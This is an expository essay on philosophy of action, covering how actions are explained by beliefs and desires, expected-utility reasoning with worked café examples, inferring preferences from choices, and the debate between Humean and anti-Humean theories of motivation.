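# Explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires, and inferring preferences from choices

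## What does it mean to explain an action by a want and a belief?

Belief–desire explanation is the everyday way of explaining what people do. Someone acts as she does because she wants something and believes the action will get it for her. Philosophers have long argued about what it means to explain an action this way. Economists and decision theorists use a numerical version of the pattern, and anyone who tries to infer what a person wants by watching her applies it in reverse.

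Suppose a woman leaves her office, crosses the street and goes into a café. When a colleague asks why, she says she wanted a coffee. Few people would ask for more, but her answer leaves out the beliefs that also explain what she did. She believed that the place across the road was an open café, and that she could get there and back, since she had twenty minutes and some change and the road was clear.

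The explanation needs each of its parts. If she wanted nothing that the café could give her, knowing its opening hours would be no reason to go, and we would look for some other want, such as getting warm or avoiding a meeting. If she thought the café was a bank, her wish for coffee would not explain why she went there. If she thought the police had closed the road until noon, she would still want coffee and believe that the café sold it, but she would see no way to act on either. If she stepped off the kerb anyway, her wish for coffee would no longer explain it. If she stayed at her desk, she would still want coffee, but there would be no action to explain.

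Her beliefs explain her action even if they are false. If the café went out of business yesterday and she has not heard, she still crosses the road, and for the same reason. Whether the café is actually open affects only whether she gets her coffee. Her belief that an action available to her now would serve something she wants is a *perceived opportunity*. This belief, which may be true or false, connects a want she may have had all morning with a particular thing to do. It is easy to overlook because the opportunity is usually obvious to everyone, as when anyone can see that the road is clear.

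### Beliefs and wants

A *belief* is a state that represents how things are. Beliefs come in degrees, and a *credence* is a belief held to some degree between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). A *desire*, or want, is a state that inclines an agent to bring something about.

Much of the modern discussion starts from the American philosopher Donald Davidson, whose *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) opens with his 1963 paper on reasons. Davidson says that anyone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believes that her action is of that kind. He calls this pair the *primary reason* for the action and makes the further, contested claim that it causes the action. Pro attitudes include moral views, tastes, social conventions and even passing fancies, and a person can have one without thinking the action worthwhile. Davidson writes that a man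 might have a yen all his life to drink a can of paint and never believe, even as he gives in, that it would be worth doing.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held kind of theory ties wanting to action. On this kind of theory, to want *p* is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring *p* about. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, notes that such an account defines desire by its function rather than by any particular feeling. The definition needs to mention belief because otherwise a woman who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter.

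Even the improved definition has trouble with some unusual cases. In Dennis Stampe's example, a tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make her double fault, and her nerves then make her serve in just that way. She is disposed to do what she believes will make her double fault, but she does not want to double fault. The definition also has trouble with wants that no action could serve, such as the wish never to have been born. Rival theories define desire by pleasure, by things seeming good, by what keeps drawing one's attention, or by what drives learning from reward. Still, the action-based theory is the natural one for anyone who hopes to learn about wants from conduct. Its drawback is that a want so defined shows in conduct only through the agent's beliefs.

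Beliefs are *cognitive* states, which are supposed to fit the world. Wants are *conative* states, which we try to make the world fit. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*, and the usual illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention*. A man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the purchases don't match the shopper's list, the mistake is in what he bought, but if they don't match the detective's list, the mistake is in the list. A belief is like the detective's list and a want is like the shopper's. When the woman finds the café dark and locked, she stops believing that it is open, but she still wants coffee and looks for it elsewhere.

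Attempts to turn the picture into a definition have not gone well. Michael Smith proposed that a belief that *p* tends to disappear when the agent has a perception with the content that not-*p*, whereas a desire that *p* tends to persist and to dispose her to bring *p* about. Sobel and Copp's *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (2001) gives counterexamples to both claims. An experienced driver sees what look like puddles on a hot road and has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. A fair-weather football fan really wants her team to win, but stops wanting it once the team begins to lose. Smith's proposal could be limited to perceptions that the agent accepts as accurate, but accepting a perception as accurate already involves a belief, so the definition of belief would be circular. This is a good objection to anyone who hopes to define belief and desire in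 other terms. It is a much weaker objection to using the contrast as a rough guide for people who already have both notions, and a rough guide is enough to explain the woman's crossing.

### One action, several descriptions

The woman also made a cyclist brake by crossing the street. She crossed because she wanted coffee, but she did not make the cyclist brake for that reason or any other. Yet crossing the street and making the cyclist brake were a single action.

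The standard example is Davidson's. A man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man's wanting to turn on the light explains his flipping the switch. If a reason explained an action however it was described, the same want would also have to be his reason for alerting the prowler, which is absurd. So a primary reason explains an action only *under a description*. The agent must have a pro attitude towards actions with some property, and must believe that the action, under that description, has the property. The man wanted light and believed that flipping the switch would produce it. He had no want that alerting a prowler would serve, and *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks 2004) adds that he did not know he was alerting anyone.

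There is no obvious limit to the number of ways an action can be described, because each further effect supplies another description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* reports that Joel Feinberg named this the "accordion effect". This is a practical problem for an observer, who sees the agent's movements and their effects and must decide which effects she had in mind before asking what she wanted. Someone who saw only the prowler run off might think the householder had planned to scare him.

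### From the plain schema to the graded one

In its plain form the pattern has three lines:

- The agent wants G.
- The agent believes that doing A now would bring about G.
- So the agent does A.

It is not a law that people who want something and believe an action would get it will take that action. Henk bij de Weg, in *Reason and the structure of Davidson's "Desire-Belief Model"*, takes a version of this principle from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who immediately adds that it is too strong as it stands. The woman may want coffee and see that she could get one by crossing the street, but stay at her desk because she wants even more to finish a letter. Or she may not cross because there is a kiosk in the lobby. Speaks accordingly states Davidson's claim as a one-way conditional: if someone acts for a reason, then she has a pro attitude and a belief that fit the action. It doesn't follow that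 she will act in a particular way merely because she has such an attitude and belief.

Another complaint is that an explanation can fit the plain form and still leave us puzzled. Bij de Weg imagines a husband who flips the light switch in a room full of sunshine. His wife learns almost nothing from being told that he wanted the light on and believed the switch would turn it on, until she finds out that he has just put in a new bulb. Bij de Weg concludes that the plain form lacks a premise about the occasion for acting as the agent experienced it. The case can also be read as showing that these explanations come in chains. The husband wanted the light on because he wanted to check the bulb, and he wanted to check it because he believed he had just changed it. On either reading, a want and a belief may correctly explain an action but tell us little about it.

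Because wants can compete, the schema must also include how much the agent wants each thing compared with the others. The usual starting point is a *preference ordering*, a ranking of options that meets two conditions. It is *complete* if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If she can't compare two options, she is not indifferent between them, and her ranking is incomplete. The ranking is *transitive* if, whenever she likes *x* at least as much as *y* and *y* at least as much as *z*, she also likes *x* at least as much as *z*. Transitivity rules out cycles in which she prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*.

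A *utility function* then assigns numbers to the outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Such numbers always exist for a finite list that is complete and transitive, because each outcome can be given the number of outcomes, itself included, that the agent does not prefer to it. Suppose that the woman prefers a good coffee from the café to a poor one from the office machine, and the poor one to a wasted trip with no coffee. These outcomes get 3, 2 and 1. No numbers could represent a cycle, since each number would have to be larger than itself.

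Ranking the outcomes is still not enough to settle what she does, because she is not certain that the café is open. In the graded form of the schema, the agent weighs the utility of each outcome by her credence that the action would lead to it, and adds up the results. The sum is the action's *expected utility*:

EU(A) = Cr(o₁ if A) × u(o₁) + Cr(o₂ if A) × u(o₂) + …

Here Cr is her credence, u is her utility function, and o₁, o₂ and so on are the possible outcomes of doing A. She does whichever available action has the highest expected utility.

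Suppose the good coffee is worth 10 to her, the machine coffee 4 and the wasted trip −2, and she is sure that the machine works. If her credence that the café is open is 0.8, crossing has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−2) = 7.6. Staying in has an expected utility of 4, so she crosses. If her credence drops to 0.4 and her wants stay the same, the expected utility of crossing falls to 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−2) = 2.8, so she stays in and drinks the machine coffee. The two options have equal expected utility when her credence is 0.5.

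The size of the gaps between the utilities matters, not only their order. If the utility of the machine coffee rises from 4 to 9, the ranking of the three outcomes stays the same, but even at a credence of 0.8 she now stays in, because the expected utility of going out is 7.6, which is less than 9. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, does not change which action has the highest expected utility, much as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change which of two days is warmer.

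The claim is that her choices fit some such set of numbers, not that she does this arithmetic at the kerb. Whether real people's choices fit is an empirical matter. Davidson doubted that the everyday pattern of explanation would ever become a predictive science. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* quotes his example of a man who wants to eat an acorn omelette, and who generally will "if the opportunity exists and no other desire overrides". To predict what the man does, we would need a calculus that included all of his relevant beliefs and desires, and Davidson saw no hope of refining the everyday pattern into one. Part of the reason is that we do not learn what the man wants independently of what he does, since whether he eats the omelette is some of our evidence for whether he wanted it. This doubt is about prediction, so the graded schema could still be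 a standard of rational choice.

### Forwards and backwards

We can use the schema forwards, to work out what the agent will do from what she wants and believes, as in the café calculation, or backwards, to infer from what she did what she must have wanted.

The backward inference is the harder of the two, and the café numbers show why. Suppose we see her cross, and assume that she picks the action with the highest expected utility. Writing *p* for her credence that the café is open, we learn that

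*p* × u(good coffee) + (1 − *p*) × u(wasted trip) ≥ u(machine coffee).

If we knew her utilities were 10, −2 and 4, we could conclude that *p* is at least 0.5. If we knew instead that *p* was 0.8, and kept the 10 and the −2, we could conclude that the machine coffee is worth no more than 7.6 to her. If we know neither, we have only the inequality, which can hold if she mildly likes good coffee and is very confident that the café is open, or if she craves good coffee and has only a faint hope that it is open. Anyone who infers from her crossing alone that she loves coffee has assumed, without noticing, how likely she thought the café was to be open.

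In daily life, explaining an action by only a want or only a belief is mostly harmless, because we share the person's surroundings and can usually guess the one left out. In Davidson's example, a sailor says he is easing the jib because that will stop the mainsail from backing. He states only his belief, but his hearer can infer that he wants to stop the mainsail from backing.

### Aristotle and Hume

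The plain schema dates back at least to Aristotle, whose *Motion of Animals* describes reasoning that ends in an action, as theoretical reasoning ends in a belief. For example, I need a covering, and a coat is a covering, so I need a coat; I ought to make what I need, so I make a coat. Later writers call this the *practical syllogism*. Aristotle adds that a person acts this way if nothing prevents it, and he sorts the premises into those "of the good and of the possible". The good corresponds roughly to the want, and the possible to the perceived opportunity.

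The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright gave a stricter modern version, which bij de Weg quotes: the agent intends to bring about *p*, considers that he cannot do so unless he does *x*, and therefore sets himself to do *x*. Because the agent believes *x* is *necessary*, the want and belief lead more directly to the action, but this version fits fewer cases. It doesn't fit the woman, for example, since she could have had her coffee from the machine. Davidson's version is weaker. The premises that match a primary reason imply only that the action had something desirable about it from the agent's point of view, and another action may have been more desirable.

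The sharp separation of belief from desire comes from David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume held that a desire is not a copy of anything and so represents nothing. Sobel and Copp treat talk of direction of fit as the modern way of putting his thought. Philosophers still dispute his further view that no belief could move anyone without a desire. Even without that view, the separation allows two people to agree on every fact about the café, including its prices and opening hours, while one crosses the street and the other stays at her desk.

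## Why does an agent act now, and not earlier or not at all?

A man can want to see Venice for thirty years and then buy a ticket one Tuesday. He wanted to go just as much on Monday, so his desire alone does not explain why he bought the ticket when he did. Most of his beliefs don't explain it either, since he has known for decades where Venice is and how to get there. Something must have changed on Tuesday or shortly before.

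### What sets an action off

Davidson considers this puzzle in his 1963 paper as an objection to his claim that reasons cause actions. The objection is that causes are events, but wants and beliefs are states, so they cannot cause anything. He replies that we often name states as causes. We say that a plate broke because it had a crack, or that a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect. But he concedes that a state causes something only in combination with an event. The plate may have had its crack for years before it broke when someone set it down too hard.

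The event that triggers an action is often the start of a new belief. Davidson borrows an example from the philosopher A. I. Melden of a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. The driver has wanted to arrive safely ever since he got into the car, but he signals when he notices his turn coming up. Melden had challenged causal theorists to find an event that occurs whenever someone deliberately raises an arm, and at no other time, perhaps some special feeling. Davidson admits that there is no such event, but replies that bridge collapses have causes even though no single kind of event precedes them all.

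The start of a new want can also set off an action, as when someone sees a melon and at once wants to eat it. Ferrero, in *Intention*, explains that on this view wants and beliefs are standing conditions, and only their "onslaughts", as Davidson calls them, are events. Sometimes we can't say what the event was. Someone who says "Finally I made up my mind" mentions an event but gives no reason for acting just then. Davidson is still sure that something set off the action, just as we are sure that something brought down a bridge that fell overnight. He has no special evidence for this in the case of actions, and relies on the ordinary assumption that such things have causes.

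### Having a reason and acting on it

The view that reasons can be causes was unpopular in 1963. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many of Davidson's contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not cause anything, and his paper did the most to change their minds.

Davidson's main argument is that people often have a reason to do something and do it, but for a different reason. Suppose that the woman who crossed the street for coffee also wanted to avoid a colleague who was heading for her desk, and knew she could do so by leaving. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make it reasonable to cross. Yet she may have crossed only for the coffee. In that case, Davidson says, her desire for coffee and its matching belief caused her to cross, and the other pair did not. If both pairs caused her to cross, she did so for both reasons.

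Speaks observes that the argument rests on there being no real alternative. Melden and Elizabeth Anscombe were among those who offered one. On their view, which draws heavily on the later Wittgenstein, a reason explains an action by letting us see it as part of a familiar pattern. Once we know that the driver was signalling, we understand why his arm went up. Davidson agrees that giving a reason redescribes the action, but we also redescribe events by their causes, as when we call an injury a burn. The pattern also doesn't settle whether the driver acted for that reason, since a driver who ought to signal, and who raises his arm at the corner, may be waving to a friend.

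Melden also argued that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, whereas a want is not logically distinct from the action it explains. We can't even say which want it is without mentioning the action, as in "wanting to turn on the light". Davidson replies that logical connections hold between descriptions, while causal connections hold between the events described. If A caused B, then "the cause of B caused B" is true by definition, but A still caused B. ­

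Anscombe's work raises a different worry. Hunter (2015) explains in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge* that she thought someone who acts intentionally knows what she is doing without relying on observation, inference or testimony. We seem to know our reasons in much the same way, but we don't usually learn about causes like this. Davidson points out that we can be wrong about our reasons. A man who poisons Charles may want both to save him pain and to get him out of the way, and may be mistaken about which motive moved him. Davidson adds that we can know that one event caused another without having studied many similar cases. Speaks objects, fairly, that this shows at most that a person could know the cause of her action in this direct way, and does not explain how she does.

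The objection that gave Davidson the most trouble is that causes are supposed to fall under laws, but explanations by reasons don't seem to imply any. As H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré noted, when we say that a man did something because he faced a threat, we don't imply that he would do it again in the same circumstances. Davidson answers that some law must cover the two events, but it need not describe them as a reason and an action. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, the law that covers them won't mention newspaper pages. Similarly, the law that covers a reason and an action may belong to neurology.

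The problem with this answer is that if the law is neurological, the woman's want seems to move her legs because of its neural properties, and it seems not to matter that it is a want for coffee. The philosopher Ted Honderich raised this objection, and Campbell (1993) agrees with him in *Reasons, Causes, and Eliminative Materialism*. Campbell concludes that giving a reason explains an action from the agent's own point of view, not by its causes. But coffee and the colleague both make sense of crossing from the woman's point of view, so anyone who gives up on causes still has to say what made one of them her reason.

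### Chances missed and chances imagined

If noticing an opportunity can set off an action, then an agent's behaviour depends partly on which opportunities they notice. Suppose smoke fills a theatre, and there is an unlocked door to the alley behind a curtain. Everyone wants to get out more than anything else, but nobody uses the door, because it is a real opportunity that nobody has perceived. We can't infer that they preferred the crowded main exit to the door, because they never compared the two.

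In a similar case from Davidson, a man with a gun stands next to a future tyrant without knowing who it is. In a broad sense the man is free to kill the tyrant, since he would do so if he knew who it was and wanted the tyrant dead above all. But we need a different sense of freedom when asking whether to hold him responsible for failing to act.

An agent can also perceive an opportunity that doesn't exist. In another of Davidson's examples, a man who wants to go to London, England, boards a plane marked "London" that is going to London, Ontario. He boards because he thinks the plane will take him to England. To explain why he ends up on a plane to Ontario, we have to add a fact he doesn't know.

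In *Nuts and Bolts for the Social Sciences* (1989), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster treats an action as what is left after two filters. First, physical, economic, legal and psychological constraints rule out most of what a person might conceivably do, leaving her *opportunity set*. Then some mechanism of choice, such as rational calculation or a social norm, selects one action from that set. Sometimes the constraints leave almost no options, and we learn very little about a person's tastes from what she does. Elster notes that rich and poor alike may sleep under the bridges of Paris, but the poor may have nowhere else to go.

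Elster says that people choose among the opportunities they believe they have. If a new kiosk has opened in the lobby of the woman's building and she does not know about it, an observer who does may see her walk past and conclude that she dislikes its coffee.

### Churchland's law of action

In 1970 the philosopher Paul Churchland tried to state the law behind everyday explanations of action. As Campbell sets it out, a person does A because she wants G if and only if six conditions hold:

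1. She wants G.
2. She believes that doing A is a way for her to get G in the circumstances.
3. There is no other action that she believes would get her G and that she likes as much as A or more.
4. She has no other want that overrides her want for G.
5. She knows how to do A.
6. She is able to do A.

The conditions on know-how and ability block counterexamples. A thief may want the money in a safe and believe that dialling the combination is the best way to get it, but not know the combination. A woman may be set on crossing the road but unable to because her leg has gone numb. The requirement that no alternative be equally good creates a problem. If the woman likes the café and the kiosk equally, neither option meets this requirement, so the law does not imply that she will go to either, though presumably she will go to one.

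If we read the six conditions as having to hold at the same moment, the agent acts when the last one comes to hold. Melden's driver acted when he came to believe that raising his arm now would signal his turn. Someone who wants to finish a phone call before she goes out leaves when that competing want ends, and someone whose plaster cast comes off today acts when she becomes able to. So even if we know exactly when someone acted, we can't assume that she had just noticed a chance to act.

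This may not be an empirical law. Suppose that all six conditions seem to hold, but the woman stays at her desk. A defender of the law can always say that some other want must have overridden her want for coffee. Davidson objects that it is unclear how we could show that a want is overriding except by seeing that it overrides. If he is right, the fourth condition protects the law from every possible counterexample, and we can't use the law to predict anything.

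Accepted scientific laws have exceptions too. Campbell reports that Churchland compared the principles of everyday psychology with the gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature and fails at very high pressure or density. But we can measure the density of a gas before we check whether the law holds. To test the law of action in the same way, we would need to measure how strong a want is before we see what the agent does. We could measure it roughly by asking the woman how much she wants the coffee, or by finding out what she would pay for it, and this would make the law testable.

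Once the generalization linking wants and beliefs to action is testable, it is probably false as a strict law. Davidson points out that a person can have the want and the belief and never put them together. A man who needs stamps and knows that the post office sells them may walk past it while thinking about something else. We could add a seventh condition, that the agent connects her want with her belief, but if our only evidence that she has done so is that she acts, the generalization is untestable again.

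Churchland came to treat everyday psychology as a theory that could turn out to be wrong. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, he grants that ordinary people predict one another remarkably well, but he expects neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs and desires, as the kinetic theory of heat replaced the theory that heat is a fluid. Davidson thinks that a law stated in terms of wants and beliefs will always seem to be part of what we mean by those words, while a law stated in physical terms would be empirical, but we won't find one. He is too pessimistic about rough generalisations. People with a strong, independently measured want and an obvious means of satisfying it do usually act, and we could have found that they don't.

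### The right cause in the wrong way

A want and a belief can give an agent a reason to make a movement, and cause that movement, without the agent making it intentionally. Davidson imagines a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope, and who knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. This want and belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens, but he does not let go on purpose. Philosophers call such cases *deviant causal chains*.

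The causal chain can also go wrong after the agent has acted. In an example that Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man tries to shoot someone and misses, but his gunfire frightens some wild pigs, which run over the other man and kill him. David Armstrong proposes requiring that events follow, at least roughly, the route the agent had in mind. This requirement handles the pig case but not the climber's, in which the chain goes wrong before his fingers move.

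For the climber, Speaks describes a different requirement, that the want and belief must keep guiding the movement while it happens. A climber who was letting go on purpose could tighten his grip again if he changed his mind, but the unnerved climber has lost control of his hand. Hunter notes that the climber also lacks Anscombe's kind of knowledge of what he is doing, and is puzzled that Davidson never used this to exclude the case. Harry Frankfurt's view was more radical. He thought it implausible that an action differs from a mere happening only in its earlier history, and looked instead at what goes on during the movement. Requiring continued guidance answers much of his objection while keeping the claim that wants and beliefs cause actions.

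Davidson despaired of saying in general what the right way of causing an action is. Ferrero suggests that Davidson did not think this refuted his theory, because he never expected to reduce psychological notions to purely causal ones. That is a reasonable position for a philosopher who wants to know what kind of explanation a reason gives. It is less satisfactory for an observer who sees the climber's grip loosen and knows what he wanted, but cannot tell from this whether he let go intentionally.

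### Plans made earlier

On Monday a woman decides to catch the 8.15 train on Friday. On Friday she leaves home at eight without thinking about it. She wants to get to the city and believes that the train will take her there, but she had the same desire and belief on Monday. She leaves at eight on Friday because of the decision she made on Monday.

Davidson's 1963 account cannot include this, because he then held that the word "intention" does not name a state of mind. By 1978 he had changed his mind. He noticed that someone can intend to build a squirrel house without ever taking a step towards building it. He came to identify an intention with an unconditional judgement in favour of acting.

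The American philosopher Michael Bratman goes further in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He treats intentions as parts of plans and thinks they can't be reduced to wants and beliefs. The woman may want both to catch the train and to stay in bed, and neither want settles what she will do. Once she intends to catch the train, she has to work out how to get a ticket, and she can't also plan to have breakfast at home at nine. She doesn't reconsider every morning unless she learns something new. Bratman argues that people need intentions because they have little time to deliberate and have to coordinate with others and with their own future selves.

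One reply is that an intention is just a strong want combined with a belief about when to act. This has difficulty with ties. Suppose two routes to the station are equally good and the woman picks one. She may now arrange to meet a friend along the way, even though she still likes the two routes equally and judges neither to be better. Her wants don't explain why she is planning around this route and not the other. At least in cases like this, Bratman seems right that an intention adds something. The woman still has to notice that it is eight o'clock, but her plan explains why noticing the time is enough to get her out of the door.

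### Acting against one's own judgement

*Weakness of will* is a problem for the natural idea that, if reasons are causes, the reasons an agent thinks are best will be the strongest causes. Davidson calls an action weak-willed, or incontinent, if the agent does it intentionally while judging that something else he believes he could do would be better, all things considered.

Weakness of will doesn't always involve temptation. In Davidson's example, a man has just relaxed in bed after a hard day when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. His teeth are strong, and he may lose a night's sleep if he gets up, so he judges that all things considered he should stay where he is. Then he gets up and brushes his teeth. Weakness of will doesn't always involve losing control either. J. L. Austin describes calmly taking two portions of ice cream at a college dinner where there is one for each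 person.

The puzzle is that three plausible claims seem to be inconsistent:

- If someone wants to do x more than y, and believes he is free to do either, he will do x if he intentionally does either.
- If someone judges that x would be better than y, he wants to do x more than y.
- People sometimes act against their better judgement.

Davidson keeps all three by distinguishing two kinds of judgement. "Given everything I have considered, staying in bed is better" is a conditional judgement. Conditional judgements can point in opposite directions without contradiction, as in "given the falling barometer, it will probably rain" and "given the red sky, it probably won't". "Staying in bed is better" is an unconditional judgement, and only unconditional judgements lead directly to action. The man makes the conditional judgement in favour of staying in bed and the unconditional one in favour of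 getting up. He doesn't contradict himself, but he is irrational, because he fails to do what he judges best in light of all his reasons. He has a reason to brush his teeth, but no reason to act on it over his better reason for staying in bed.

This ingenious solution lets Davidson say that the strongest cause need not be the reason the agent thinks best. Its weak point is the case of a man who concludes unconditionally that staying in bed is better, and gets up anyway. Davidson has to say that this never happens, but many people will think it has happened to them. The solution also bears on Churchland's law, because if one want can override another that the agent thinks more important, we can't find out which want is overriding by asking her what she thinks best.

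### Changing activity without a new belief

In *The Dynamics of Action* (1970), the psychologists John Atkinson and David Birch point out that people and animals are always doing something, even if only resting. So they think we should ask why an agent changes from one activity to another, not what stirs her from inactivity. In their theory, an agent has a *tendency* towards each activity, and at any moment she does the one with the strongest tendency. An *instigating force*, such as the smell of food, strengthens a tendency, and a *consummatory force*, which comes from doing the activity, weakens it. The tendency's strength changes at a rate equal to the instigating force minus the consummatory force.

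Suppose that the woman is reading at her desk. Her tendency to read starts at 10 and falls by 1 a minute, while her tendency to go for coffee starts at 4 and rises by 1 a minute. After *t* minutes, their strengths are

reading = 10 − *t*

coffee = 4 + *t*

After two minutes the tendency to keep reading is still stronger, at 8 to 6. The two tendencies are equal at minute 3, when 10 − *t* = 4 + *t* and both are 7. After that the tendency to go for coffee is stronger, so she gets up. She has believed all along that the café is open and the road is clear. If she had smelled coffee from the start, and this had made the tendency to go for coffee rise by 2 a minute, she would have got up at minute 2.

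Neither a new belief nor a new want sets off her action at minute 3. Davidson could say that the event that sets it off is the crossing of the two tendencies, much as a bridge may fall when slow corrosion leaves it too weak for its ordinary load. But if someone saw her get up and asked what she had just noticed, the answer would be that she had noticed nothing new. She still needs to believe that she can get coffee across the road. That belief helps explain why she goes there, but not why she goes at minute 3.

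Once we know when she got up, we can easily draw two lines that cross at that moment, so the theory is informative only if the rates that fit her behaviour on some days predict when she will get up on other days. Even then, we could not tell from a faster rise whether she wanted coffee more or had become more confident of getting it, because a tendency combines the two in one number.

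## Can a belief move an agent without a separate desire?

Every explanation so far has paired a desire with a belief. Some philosophers think that a belief can sometimes move a person to act by itself. A woman who comes to believe that she ought to ring her mother may pick up the phone, and we may not need to add that she also wanted to ring. If her belief alone can move her, an observer who sees her ring can't infer that she had any such desire before she formed the belief.

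According to the *Humean theory of motivation*, people act only when they have a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, so a belief alone never moves them. The American philosopher David Lewis (1999), in *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, defends the theory against a case that seems to refute it. In this case, your department must choose between two candidates. Neiss is an old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but he is slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good, all things considered. You seem to have acted on this belief against all your desires.

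Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others cold. Your desire to work with Neiss is warm, because you take pleasure in the prospect. Your desire to hire the best candidate is cold, but it can still move you. Hume had left room for cold desires because, as Lewis notes in *Desire as belief II* (1999; first published 1996), he called some passions "calm".

This answer protects the theory, but if we counted every motive as a cold desire, it would protect the theory against any case. A Humean needs an argument that there must be a desire whenever someone acts for a reason.

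### Smith's argument

The best-known argument comes from Michael Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*. It concerns *motivating* reasons, the psychological states that explain what someone does, and not *normative* reasons, the considerations that would justify it. It has three premises:

- To have a motivating reason is, in part, to have a goal.
- To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
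- To be in a state that the world must fit is to have a desire.

It follows that anyone with a motivating reason has a desire.

The premise that reasons involve goals is hard to deny. Someone who acts for a reason is trying to achieve something, and we haven't given her reason until we have said what she is trying to achieve. The premise that goals are states the world must fit relies on the contrast in direction of fit. When the woman notices that she hasn't rung her mother, she keeps the goal and rings. The remaining premise, that states the world must fit are desires, is plausible because Smith uses "desire" to mean only a disposition to bring something about, so Lewis's cold desires qualify.

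Sobel and Copp's examples of the puddles and the fair-weather fan count against Smith's definition of direction of fit. Alex Gregory also objects to that definition in *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012), and proposes to explain direction of fit in normative terms, roughly by how beliefs and desires ought to behave rather than how they do. But an anti-Humean can accept all three of Smith's premises. Philip Pettit complained in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987) that Smith had missed the central issue between the two sides. Smith's conclusion that a desire is present whenever someone acts for a reason leaves open whether a belief produced the desire, and even whether the desire is a belief.

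### Desires that come from beliefs

Thomas Nagel had taken up the first of these possibilities in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He distinguishes *unmotivated* desires, such as hunger, which come over us, from *motivated* desires, which we reach by deliberating. For example, a man who finds his fridge empty decides to go shopping, and then wants to go. Nagel grants that anyone who acts intentionally wants, in some sense, to do what she is doing, but he denies that this desire must have helped to move her. We might ascribe it to her only because her reasons moved her.

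Nagel's main example is prudence. Suppose a woman learns that she will have to live in Rome next year and starts studying Italian, though she has no present desire for Italian for its own sake. A Humean will say that she already wanted her future to go well and has now learned how to serve this desire. Nagel thinks that recognising that she herself will need Italian is enough to motivate her. Both accounts include a desire to study. They disagree about whether an earlier desire explains it, and her behaviour would be the same either way.

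Jonathan Dancy goes further in *Moral Reasons* (1993). He holds that a complete motivating state consists of two beliefs, one about how things are and another about how they would be if the agent acted. On his view, wanting to act is the state of being moved by these beliefs, so the desire is not a separate thing that helps to move her.

Depression raises an obvious objection to the view that a belief can motivate by itself. A depressed woman may still believe that she ought to ring her mother but feel no inclination to do it. If the belief was enough to move her last month, why isn't it enough now? Dancy answers that a state can motivate by itself on one occasion without doing so on every occasion. Striking a match lights it only if it is dry, but the dryness is a condition for lighting and not a second source of ignition. Likewise, freedom from depression may be a condition that lets the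 belief motivate her, and not another motive. This is a fair answer, though a Humean will ask why that condition shouldn't count as a desire, since losing it has the same effect as losing a desire.

Another proposal is that some states are both beliefs and desires. J. E. J. Altham named them *besires*. Such a state would need both directions of fit, which involves no contradiction if the belief and the desire have different contents. The woman believes that ringing her mother would be good, and wants to ring her. Learning that she hasn't rung gives her no reason to doubt that ringing would be good, so one state could be both the belief and the desire.

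Depression is the harder problem for besires. If the belief and the desire are one state, the depressed woman can't lose the desire and keep the belief. Defenders, following John McDowell, can say that she no longer sees her mother's loneliness quite as she used to, even if she describes it in the same words. Perhaps so, but we would want evidence of that change besides the fact that she doesn't ring her mother.

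Gregory's *Desire as Belief* (2021) may be the most developed version of the anti-Humean view. He holds that to want to do something is to believe that you have a reason to do it. You can believe this without believing that you have most reason to do it, so the woman at her desk can want both to get coffee and to finish her letter. The view also explains how a desire could be a mistake. Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Gregory thinks someone with that preference misjudges how much the two things matter.

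This view has difficulty with desires that seem to involve no judgement that the act is worth doing. Davidson's man has a yen to drink paint but never thinks it worth doing. David Velleman, in *The Guise of the Good*, complains that the agent in much philosophy of action is "a square", who does nothing intentionally unless he regards it or its results as desirable. Dogs also want their dinners, though it is odd to credit them with beliefs about reasons. A defender can reply that the dog represents the food as something to go for, without having our concept of a reason, and that the paint drinker either sees some tiny point in drinking it or has a mere urge. But the less the defender requires of the belief, the harder it is to distinguish from a desire.

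### The Humean reply

In *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, Neil Sinhababu (2008) defends a strong version of the Humean theory. He holds that desire is necessary for action, and that reasoning can give someone a new desire only if it starts from a desire they already have. On this view, the woman bound for Rome can reason her way to wanting to study Italian only if she starts from something she already wants.

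Stephen Darwall had offered an example against this view. Roberta grew up in comfort and knows little about hardship. At university she sees a film about the miserable conditions of textile workers and decides to join a boycott. Darwall thinks we need not suppose she had a desire to relieve suffering before she saw the film. Sinhababu thinks she did, but that nothing had yet aroused it. In later work he argues that desire does more than cause action. It also directs attention towards its object, makes the thought of getting it pleasant and the thought of missing it unpleasant, and has a stronger effect when something presents the object vividly. He sees these effects in Roberta, who can't stop thinking about the workers, is upset by the film, and is relieved to learn that she can help.

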